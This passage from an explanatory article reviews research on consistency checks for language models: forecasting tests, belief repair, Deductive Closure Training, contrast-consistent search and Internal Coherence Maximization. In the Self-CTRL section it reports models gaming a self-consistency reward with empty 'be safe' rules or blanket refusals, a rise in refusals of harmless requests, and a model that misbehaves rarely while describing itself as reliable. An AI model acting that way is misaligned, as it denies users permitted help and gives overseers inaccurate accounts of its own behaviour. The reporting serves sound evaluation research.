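| Inverse problem | What is 391 ÷ 17? What is 17 times that answer? | The second answer is 391 |
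| Conditional probability | Will the central bank cut interest rates? If it does, will house prices rise? Will both happen? | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

The first three examples come from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), and the weather example comes from Hess and Levine. Fluri and colleagues also tested models on quantities that can move in only one direction. For instance, the men's 100-metre record cannot be slower in 2028 than in 2025.

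Some relations constrain an answer much more tightly than others. Once a model has given a probability for a statement, the negation rule allows only one probability for its opposite, while the implication rule allows a range. A model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the tournament and a 51 per cent chance of surviving the group stage passes the implication check, even though those figures imply only a 1 per cent chance that Argentina survives the group stage and is knocked out later. However, a model probably draws on the same passages of training text to answer a question and its negation, so agreement between those answers is weaker evidence than agreement with the answer to a question about a consequence.

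A check is also worthless if the assumed relation does not hold. A careful forecaster might give slightly different answers to the banana questions, because "by 2035" could include the year 2035 and "before 2035" could not. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some that describe different events.

### Writing the questions and asking them separately

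Writing thousands of related questions by hand would take too long, so developers have language models do it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a system for questions about future events. They collected questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated more from news articles. GPT-4o then combined these into groups of related questions. For example, from "Will P happen?" and "Will Q happen?", it wrote one question asking whether both will happen and another asking whether at least one will.

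Combining questions at random produces absurd ones, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40 per cent. A model therefore scores 2,000 possible combinations by how relevant their questions are to one another, and the system keeps the best 200 for each check. A model then rejects groups with faulty logic, such as a "negation" whose conditions are not the exact opposite of the original's. None of these steps requires knowing how the events turned out.

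The system then puts each question to the forecaster separately. If the first answer is in the model's context, the model can make the second one match, and their agreement is then no evidence that either is right. Fluri and colleagues found how easily this happens when they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. The two probabilities should add up to 1. They were off by more than 0.2 in 19 of 175 pairs before this change, and in only 5 afterwards. But GPT-4 showed no sign of becoming more consistent in general. Serious violations rose from 13 to 18 of 104 groups of paraphrases and from 30 to 35 of 51 groups of conditional probabilities, though these increases are small enough to be chance.

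### Scoring a violation

The simplest score is the difference between the model's answer and the value implied by its other answers. If a model gives P(A) = 0.7 and P(B given A) = 0.8, then P(A and B) should be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the model gives 0.3 instead, its answers are inconsistent by 0.26, but the check doesn't show which number is wrong. The 0.3 may be too low, but it would be correct if P(A) were 0.375 or P(B given A) were about 0.43.

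Paleka and colleagues point out two faults in scores like this. First, the scores treat probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation the same as 0.89 and 0.01, since both totals miss 1 by 0.1. The second pair is worse, because 0.89 implies an 11 per cent chance that the statement is false and 0.01 implies a 1 per cent chance. Second, misses from different checks have no common unit, so it is unclear how to add them up.

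They measure inconsistency in money. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60 per cent chance of winning an election. A trader sells the model a ticket on each party for 60 cents, which pays a dollar if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. Economists call this arbitrage, and the size of the guaranteed profit can serve as the violation score.

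For the actual score, they imagine a market in which a trader can change the price of a statement from q to p. The trader then receives log p − log q if the statement proves true, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it proves false. The score V is the largest total that the trader can guarantee across all the outcomes that logic allows. For a statement and its negation, this works out as

V = −2 log(√[P(A)(1 − P(not A))] + √[(1 − P(A))P(not A)]).

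Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give a score nearly six times as high.

In the conditional example, the trader does best by moving the prices from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3 to about 0.61, 0.70 and 0.42. This earns 0.07 whatever happens, provided bets on B given A are void when A does not occur. The new prices are consistent, so the calculation gives a corrected forecast as well as a score. It adjusts all three prices because its inputs don't show which one was wrong.

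A second score in the same paper allows for noise differently. It compares the model with an imaginary forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. The score is how many standard deviations the model's answers are from what such a forecaster could produce.

### Answers that people cannot mark

Chess programs play far better than people, so nobody can reliably say whether a program has assessed a position correctly. But anyone who knows the rules can see that some positions are equivalent. If there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, rotating the board makes no difference to the game. Fluri and colleagues used this to test Leela Chess Zero, one such program, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

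They generated 200,000 such positions and rotated or mirrored each one. The rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. They also checked whether the rating stayed about the same after the program's recommended move was played. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. After Black played that move, Leela gave Black no chance of winning.

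Leela rarely failed these tests on randomly sampled positions, but a program that searched for positions Leela judged inconsistently found up to nine times as many serious failures. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A language model that passes many ordinary checks could likewise fail on a user's unusual question.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. The table gives the percentage of question groups with serious violations.

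| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Paraphrase | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Quantities that move in one direction | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Conditional probability | 68.6 | 58.8 |

We should expect some inconsistency from models that sample their answers, but asking the same question four times produced less than a fifth as many serious violations as asking four paraphrases. Both models are old, and newer ones would presumably do better on negation and paraphrase. Conditional probability seems harder, since GPT-4 was barely better at it than its predecessor.

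Bail decisions have no known correct answers either, partly because nobody learns whether a suspect who stayed in jail would have reoffended. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with altered versions that made each record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused a suspect bail on one record but granted it on a worse one. Regardless of one's views on bail, at least one decision in each pair must be wrong.

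Occasionally the pattern of failures also suggests which answers are wrong. In another test, a model decided whether court cases involved a human rights violation, and the researchers reworded the fact it relied on most. Half of its findings of no violation changed, compared with 7 per cent of its findings of a violation. Someone using this model would have good reason to be more suspicious of its findings of no violation.

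### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Forecasts can be used to test whether consistency goes with accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. Paleka and colleagues took eight models, ran most of them both with and without written reasoning, and used questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the squared-error penalty. The table gives the correlations for the arbitrage score. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted the Brier score perfectly, and 0 would mean that it did not predict it at all.

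| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both events happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| At least one event happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability check did well on both sets of questions, while the negation check was useful on one and misleading on the other. One likely reason is that a forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question never violates the rules for negation or paraphrase. It does violate the rule for conditional probability, because its answers for P(A) and P(B given A) multiply to 0.25, while its answer for P(A and B) is 0.5.

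These correlations are less impressive than they look, partly because better models tend to be better at everything, including consistency. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, and the combined consistency score was only slightly more informative than the exam. There were also few forecasters, and picking the best of ten checks somewhat overstates how well it works. Paleka and colleagues also cite a study of TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions that Greenblatt wanted to train on, which found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases.

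This result may also not apply to the proposed loop, because Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters with one another. Their result could help a developer choose between two models, but the loop has to choose between two answers from one model. A correlation across models does not show that a model's more consistent answers are its more accurate ones.

They did test something closer to the loop, by repairing GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. Their program takes a question, generates related ones, collects the model's probabilities, and returns a repaired probability for the original question. It can also repeat the process on its own output. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

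This does not contradict the theorem that replacing inconsistent probabilities with the nearest consistent ones always improves the score, because the theorem applies to the whole list of answers, not to each one. Hess and Levine state that the penalty for the whole list falls by at least the size of the violation. For example, when a model gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, the repair changes these to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the statement turns out to be true, the forecast for its negation has improved by slightly more than the forecast for the statement has worsened, but a user who asked only about the statement gets the worse forecast.

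### Choosing between two answers

Repair works better when the related answers bring in other facts. Suppose someone asks when a village church was built. The model gives "about 1450" a probability of 0.3 and "about 1520" a probability of 0.7, so on its own judgement it would answer 1520. It then rates three related statements:

- A will of 1480 left money to repair the church roof (0.9).
- The bishop who consecrated the church died in 1495 (0.8).
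- The walls are made of bricks from a kiln that opened in 1510 (0.6).

A church built around 1450 conflicts only with the statement about the bricks. A church built around 1520 conflicts with the will and the bishop. A program can now compare complete sets of beliefs, in which every statement is either true or false and nothing conflicts. It multiplies the probabilities, using 1 minus the probability for each statement that the set rejects. The best set for each date is

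1450: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.0864
1520: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0084.

The earlier date wins by about 10 to 1, although the model initially thought it less than half as likely as the later one.

Odds make it easier to see what each statement contributes. The model starts with odds of 3 to 7 for the earlier date, 1450. A statement with a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so the will multiplies the odds for 1450 by 9. The bishop multiplies them by 4, and the bricks divide them by 1.5. The result depends heavily on very confident answers. If the model had wrongly given the will 0.99 instead of 0.9, the final odds would have been about 113 to 1. Calibration therefore matters more here than in a vote, where every answer counts once.

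Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the statements are independent. Suppose instead that the model learned about both the will and the bishop from one local history, which it considers 90 per cent likely to be reliable. The two statements are then true or false together, and they should count as one:

1450: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.108
1520: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.042.

The ratio falls to about 2.6 to 1. This still favours the earlier date, but a developer who had trusted the first calculation would have been far too confident in that date. A model's answers do not come labelled with their sources, so the developer may not know which calculation applies.

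The program could instead add up all the permitted sets for each date, rather than taking only the best. With independent statements this makes little difference, and the ratio is 8.6 to 1. With the shared source the ratio drops to 1.7 to 1, because the best set for 1520 can only accept the bricks or reject them, and adding both possibilities helps that date more. Either calculation is trivial for four statements, but the number of possible sets doubles with each statement added, so searching over many answers jointly is a separate problem.

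### Repairing beliefs without training

Researchers have used calculations like this since at least 2021, when Kassner and colleagues introduced BeliefBank. It stored a model's yes-or-no answers about things such as animals and plants, along with rules linking those answers, for example that if a swallow is a bird, it has wings. When the answers broke the rules, a solver looked for the set of reversals with the lowest total penalty. The system could also show the model relevant stored answers before asking the next question.

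Two methods from 2022 rely less on rules written in advance. In maieutic prompting, from Jung and colleagues, a model explains why a claim would be true and why it would be false, then does the same for each explanation. A solver then finds the verdicts that fit together best. ConCoRD, from Mitchell and colleagues, takes several candidate answers to each of several questions. A second model, trained to recognise whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, estimates which candidates conflict, and a solver selects the best combination. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so the developer has to repeat the work for every new question.

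The negation rule can also help to find beliefs in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Hess and Levine describe a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a probe, a simple formula that turns this activity into a probability. If q is the probe's output for a statement and q′ its output for the negation, training lowers

(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)².

The first term penalises violations of the negation rule. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would satisfy the rule perfectly. Training needs no labelled answers, but swapping q and q′ leaves the expression unchanged. A probe that rates every false statement as true therefore gets the same score as one that is always right, and telling them apart requires outside knowledge. Hess and Levine propose adding more related statements and more probes, because they think real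 beliefs should obey all the laws of probability, not only this one.

### Deductive Closure Training

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, made the repair part of training, so that the model would keep the benefit. Llama-2-7B first writes a claim, then writes statements that the claim implies and statements that contradict it. It gives each one a probability of being true. A program finds the most probable consistent set of true and false labels, as in the church example. The developers then fine-tune the model on those labels.

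Suppose the model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and one of its implications 0.3. Accepting the claim requires accepting the implication, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Rejecting both gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the program labels the claim false. An unlikely implication can therefore cause the program to reject a claim that the model rated as likely. But plausible implications can't rescue a claim that starts below 0.5, because rejecting the claim puts no constraint on the other labels. This is logically sound, since false claims often have true implications. "Istanbul is the capital of Turkey" implies that Istanbul is in Turkey, but the truth of the second statement is no reason to believe the first. This limit doesn't apply to the church example because both dates conflict with something the model rates as likely.

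The researchers tested the method on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. The table gives accuracy over three runs when the model received no labelled training data.

| Training data | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None, only four worked examples in the prompt | 71.7 |
| The model's own claims that it found plausible | 80.0 ± 4.6 |
| Claims, implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5 ± 2.8 |
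| Claims, implications and contradictions, with the consistency step | 83.5 ± 3.0 |

Accuracy rose by about 12 points without any labels. Most of the gain appeared when the model trained only on its own plausible claims, without related statements. Adding the related statements raised accuracy by another 3.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. They seem to help only if the program removes contradictions, since training on them without that step did worse than leaving them out.

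A harder test used 250 pairs of similar claims, such as two about where the actor Zendaya grew up. Only one claim in each pair was true. Before Deductive Closure Training, the model accepted both claims in 34.4 per cent of pairs. The full method reduced this to 19.2 per cent, with 73.0 per cent accuracy. Training on plausible claims alone reduced it to 20.4 per cent, with 72.2 per cent accuracy. The full method clearly improved the model, but these results are weak evidence that checking related statements caused the improvement.

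The paper also proves that a simplified version of the method must help under certain conditions. Suppose that at least 80 per cent of the model's starting answers are correct, and that showing it a correct answer to a related question raises its chance of getting a new question right by a factor of at least 1 ÷ 0.8, for example from 40 to 50 per cent. The correct starting answers then contribute at least 0.8 × 50 = 40 per cent, which equals the original accuracy, and any right answers that follow from wrong starting answers raise it further. By the same reasoning, we should expect the method to fail when few starting answers are correct. If only 30 per cent were, each correct one would have to more than triple the model's chance.

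Akyürek and colleagues found clearer benefits when the starting statements came from a trusted source. A model trained on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often fails to name Karen Lawrence's child. With ordinary fine-tuning, a model answered 2.2 per cent of such reversed questions correctly. When it was also trained on implications it had generated, it answered 48.3 per cent correctly, though its accuracy on questions in the original direction fell from 95.3 to 87.9 per cent. This task required the model to extend facts it had been given to related questions, which is easier than deciding what is true.

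### Related questions with and without an answer key

Some methods combine related questions with known answers, so their results are weak evidence about checking answers when none are known. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) describes one such method, CREST, developed for multiple-choice tests. The model writes sixteen rationales for each question, and the program checks whether each one leads to the correct option. The model then rereads each rationale and judges, for each option in turn, whether that option is correct. The program counts how many of these judgements are right. Both checks use the answer key. The developers then fine-tune the model on rationales that did well in both checks, and afterwards train it to prefer higher-scoring rationales to lower-scoring ones.

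On ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate admission exams, Llama 3 8B scored 64.4 per cent after training on all reasoning that led to the right option. Using the follow-up questions to filter out weak reasoning raised this to 66.1, and the complete method reached 69.5. So related questions can add information even when the answer is known, because a model can reach the right option by bad reasoning. A developer without an answer key could instead check whether the verdicts on the options match the model's own choice, but reasoning that consistently supported a wrong option would then get the highest score.

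*CLARity* (2025) rewards a model when its reasoning supports its final answer. A small separate model reads the reasoning and lists the options it supports, and the reward depends on whether they match the answer. This helps catch answers that contradict the reasoning. But the reasoning and the answer belong to the same response, so their agreement is weaker evidence of truth than agreement between answers to questions asked separately.

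*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) keeps the questions separate. It studies models that judge whether a case complies with a set of rules. This task suits decomposition because the verdict on the whole set should follow from the verdicts on the individual rules. Before training, the researchers ask the original model about each rule twice, in separate calls. During training, they reward the model when its verdict on the whole set fits those earlier answers. Because the earlier answers stay fixed, the model cannot earn the reward by changing its verdicts on individual rules to match a wrong overall verdict. However, if the original model misread a rule, the reward preserves that mistake. The researchers first tried fine-tuning on consistent responses, but models produced so few that collecting them took a lot of sampling, and the training carried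 over poorly to new cases.

### Checking a model's account of itself

Questions about a model's own behaviour are a special case because the behaviour itself is the ground truth. If a model's answer is that it refuses requests for hate speech, a developer can check by sending it such requests. Agreement between the answer and the model's responses is then the same as accuracy. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026) uses this equivalence and puts into practice the consistency function from the position paper by Pres and colleagues.

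The model answers a general question about its behaviour and, in a separate context, responds to a specific request. A judge or a formula scores how well the answer predicts the response, and reinforcement learning trains the model to score higher. The developer can apply this training to the answer, the response, or both at once.

The first experiment used 100 imaginary coins with different biases. The researchers fine-tuned a model to produce sequences of flips for every coin, but told it the actual bias of only 50. For 40 of the others, they then rewarded the model for stating a bias that made its own flips probable. For example, if a sequence has 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 gives a log probability of −61 and stating 0.5 gives −69, so stating 0.7 gets a higher reward.

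They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for statements no better than giving every coin the average bias. On the 40 coins, R² against the true biases rose from −0.40 to 0.60. On the remaining ten, which the model had not practised describing, R² reached 0.63. A model that had learned the true biases of all the other 90 coins scored 0.69 on the same ten. Self-checking therefore did nearly as well on new coins as training on the true biases, although the model had already learned what a good description looks like from the 50 known biases.

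In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote short rules about how it handled ten kinds of sensitive request, such as requests for hate speech. A jury of language models scored whether its responses followed the rules. Each juror took a different ethical outlook, because jurors with different outlooks would agree more about a precise rule than a vague one.

To test the rules, the researchers had Google's Gemini read them and write requests that Llama ought to refuse. Llama refused 36 per cent of these before training, 92 per cent after training that changed only the rules, and 62 per cent after training that changed only its behaviour. The behaviour-only training also made Llama safer, reducing the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful content from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1 to 10 per cent. A comparison model trained on a judge's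 opinion of its responses, without any stated rule, did slightly better on Gemini's requests than the model with behaviour-only training, so the link to a stated rule may not have contributed much to changing behaviour.

Without precautions, the models often achieved consistency trivially by describing themselves as following the principle "be safe" in every situation. No response clearly contradicts this principle, and it predicts nothing. A model can also be perfectly consistent by claiming to refuse every request and then refusing it. Pres and colleagues prevented this with detailed instructions for writing the rules, an extra reward for engaging with requests, and continued training on ordinary instructions.

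The choice of requests also mattered. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with nearly every request, so its training data contained hardly any refusals and a vague rule scored as well as a specific one. The method can only correct a model's description of behaviour that appears during training. A model that misbehaves once in ten thousand requests could describe itself as reliable and almost never lose reward for it.

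## Choosing a whole set of answers that fit together

A program can easily compare every consistent set of beliefs about one village church, but 2,000 yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, far too many to compare. Few rules connect so many questions, either. Negation links a statement to its opposite, but nobody could write a rule linking a question about rainfall in Boston to one about the safety of MSG. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to choose all the answers together, using the model itself to measure how well most of them fit.

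### Looking for truth in the model's internal activity

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an early method, uses the model's internal representations and not its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that a model might represent a statement as false internally and still write it, for instance because it is imitating a popular myth. CCS trains a probe, without labelled examples, to try to find that internal representation. Hess and Levine later proposed extending this probe.

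CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and a program records its internal activity at the end of each text as a list of numbers. The two lists differ partly because the texts end in different words and partly because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the program subtracts the average of all the "Yes" lists from each "Yes" list, and does the same for the "No" lists. It then trains the probe, which multiplies each number by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. Training lowers the loss that Hess and Levine describe, a penalty that rises when the probabilities for the "Yes" text (p⁺) and the "No" text (p⁻) do not add up to 1 or are both far from 0. The probe's final estimate of the probability that the answer is "yes" is the average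 of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. The developers of one model had trained it on most of these sets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that made half of the answers "yes", gave 67.2 per cent. The accuracy of CCS also varied less when the wording of the prompt changed. A probe trained on the true labels reached 83.7 per cent, so CCS found only part of the information in the models.

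They also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This did not affect most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggests that a model's internal activity can hold the right answer when its output is wrong, although the evidence comes from one model.

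The test setup also helped CCS in two ways. Half of the correct answers in every set were "yes", which would rarely happen in practice. And because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ does not change the loss, the loss can't determine which of the probe's two verdicts means "true". The researchers used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, which requires an answer key.

### Other features that pass the same test

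CCS assumes that few features other than truth obey the negation rule. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of a question can obey it. For example, suppose a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0 for every question. That is the best possible score, even though the probe's output depends only on the number of letters. A second theorem shows that one can convert any probe into a probe for any other property without changing its loss, provided the loss treats the two texts symmetrically.

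These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A probe that only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations cannot count letters unless those activations already represent the count. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that training will find the most prominent feature, which may or may not be truth.

They then tested whether it could tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activity of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

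In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes learned her opinion rather than the tone of the review. This prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made her opinion unusually relevant. In another experiment, the prompt described only her general attitude, but on texts about companies almost half of the CCS probes still learned what she would say.

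Pairing the texts probably explains most of CCS's effectiveness, and the negation rule may not be essential. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, ignores the negation rule and finds the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" lists differ most from question to question. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that PCA is 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS.

CCS already removes one distracting difference by subtracting the averages for "Yes" and "No". To remove others, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the pairs of texts into clusters first, then subtracting each cluster's own averages. If the "Banana" prompts land in one cluster and the "Shed" prompts in another, this removes the difference between them too. The method depends on the clusters matching the distraction, which a developer can't easily check without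 knowing what the distraction is.

Farquhar and colleagues predicted that later consistency-based methods would have similar problems, especially in failing to distinguish a model's knowledge from what a simulated character would say. The best-known later method requires more than consistency.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, work with a base model's labels and not its internal activity. A developer supplies a few thousand inputs, each consisting of a claim that could be true or false, such as "this solution to the problem is correct". Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

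U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled inputs) − I(D).

Here yᵢ is the label of input xᵢ, I(D) counts the contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. To compute one term, a program hides a label, shows the model the other inputs with their labels as worked examples, and reads the probability the model gives to the hidden label. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern the model can pick up from the examples.

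The paper explains this with four statements:

- x₁: lying is more harmless than honesty.
- x₂: honesty is more harmless than lying.
- x₃: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- x₄: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are sixteen ways to label these statements true or false. Logically, x₁ and x₂ must have opposite labels, as must x₃ and x₄, which leaves four options. In two of these, x₂ and x₄ have different labels, so honesty counts as harmless but honest code does not, or the other way round. A model that has learned what "harmless" means can't easily predict one of these labels from the other. Of the remaining two options, the model assigns a higher probability to x₂ and x₄ both being true than to both being false, so the chosen labels for x₁ to x₄ are false, true, false, true.

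The table uses invented probabilities to show how the parts of the score interact. It assumes α = 50, the value that Wen and colleagues start from. The formula for I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for x₁ to x₄ | Probability of each label given the others | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102.2 |
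| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

In practice, labelling every answer true can get the best score, because a label that never changes is easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is too small to matter. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their program also repairs them directly.

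### The search

ICM builds up the set of labels step by step:

1. The program picks eight inputs, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another input, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable after seeing the others. It favours unlabelled inputs that a logical rule links to labelled ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the program tries each consistent combination of labels for the two inputs and chooses the one with the highest score.
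4. It keeps the new set of labels if the score has risen. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the new set with probability exp(Δ ÷ T), and otherwise goes back to the old one.

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. With the paper's settings, the program accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 points about 61 per cent of the time at the beginning and about 2 per cent of the time after 1,000 steps. Accepting some worse sets early helps the search escape a set that no single change can improve. This technique, simulated annealing, finds good sets but does not guarantee the best one.

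The number of labels at the start matters. When Wen and colleagues started with a random label for every input, the search often got stuck. When they started with none, the model had no examples to learn the task from and did little better than guessing. Starting with all eight labels wrong reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, because the program could revisit them later. The program took two to four steps per label on average.

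### How well it works

After the search, the developer fine-tunes the model on the resulting labels. Wen and colleagues did this with base models from Meta's Llama 3 family on several tasks. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model judged whether a worked solution was right, including its intermediate steps. For TruthfulQA, it judged whether an answer was true, and for Alpaca, a set of user requests, it judged which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. The only logical rules were that two different answers to a question cannot both be right, and that two responses cannot each be better than the other.

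The table gives accuracy on separate test questions. The last column is for the same model fine-tuned on correct labels or, for Alpaca, on crowdworkers' labels. The CCS figures are for the part of the model where CCS worked best.

| Task | Asked directly | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Correct or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
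| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author's gender | – | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

ICM's labels did almost as well as correct labels, and better than labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model trained on a great deal of human feedback. Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical of their results. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them reproduced it independently with a different model and code.

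In the Alpaca experiment, each training label came from one person, while the test compared models with the majority view of four people. ICM therefore beat training on single opinions, which is useful but gives little evidence of how it would compare with careful experts. It also agreed with the majority only 68 per cent of the time.

The gender task was meant to show what happens when a model is better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which the man had written. Five hired annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time, so their labels made poor training data. ICM reached almost 80 per cent. Wen and colleagues say they wanted to study how far pretrained models already have this ability, not to improve it. The result is good evidence that a developer can bring out an ability that the available human raters lack. However, the model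 already had the ability, and the task description named the concept the model needed.

Which labels are wrong matters as well as how many. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and reversed some at random until they matched ICM's accuracy, then used each set as examples in a prompt. ICM's labels gave much better results. Wen and colleagues suspect that these labels agree better with the model's understanding of the task. ICM's mistakes may also fall mostly on questions the model would get wrong anyway, whereas random mistakes obscure the pattern on easy questions. Wilson and colleagues found that systematic errors did more harm than random ones when they trained models on rewards, but their systematic errors depended on response length, so training pushed the model towards something other than correctness.

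Without the logical rules, the program almost always gave every Alpaca input the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where removing the rules made the results only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to accuracy and that the rules mainly prevent this collapse to a single label.

### An assistant trained without human labels

ICM labels inputs as true or false, but its labels can also help train a model that writes answers. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant to write responses that the reward model scored highly. Both models started from the base version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. For comparison, they trained a second assistant the same way on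 the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products.

Here the inputs were too long for thousands of examples to fit into one prompt, so the researchers changed the algorithm. They divided the inputs into several groups, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all the groups but one, and used it to relabel the remaining group. Where labels contradicted each other, the program kept the one with the highest probability and changed the others to be consistent with it. Repeating this makes each label predictable from the labels in the other groups.

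A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants and gave them about the same average score. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. In an earlier version of the paper, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the unsupervised assistant beat its counterpart. The newer result is less striking but probably more relevant, because it involves a stronger model and a stronger assistant for comparison.

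The accuracy of the reward models supports the same conclusion. On a standard test, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels, by 15.2 per cent for Haiku and 6 per cent for Sonnet. When both methods used 5,000 pairs, ICM was slightly better for Haiku but worse for Sonnet. One might have expected the opposite, since Sonnet is the stronger model and should have more knowledge for ICM to bring out. On two difficult parts of the test, chat and mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 per cent. Those labels apparently gave Sonnet information that its own judgements could not provide.

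Human input shaped both assistants. People chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest" and the responses to compare, and the Opus reward model's scores reflect its developers' choices. Wen and colleagues expect that people would still have to write down the principles a model should follow and check that the model understands them as intended.

### Concepts the model does not find

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and collected pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. No method could have done well without more information, but the result illustrates that ICM finds the concept the model associates with the task description, which may not be the one the developer had in mind.

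A harder case is the one Farquhar and colleagues raised, where the right concept is present but another is more prominent. Mutual predictability does not obviously solve this problem. If the answers Alice likes are all labelled "true", a model can learn this pattern from the examples and predict each label from the others, so the set scores highly. The method therefore relies on truth being easier to learn than any competing pattern.

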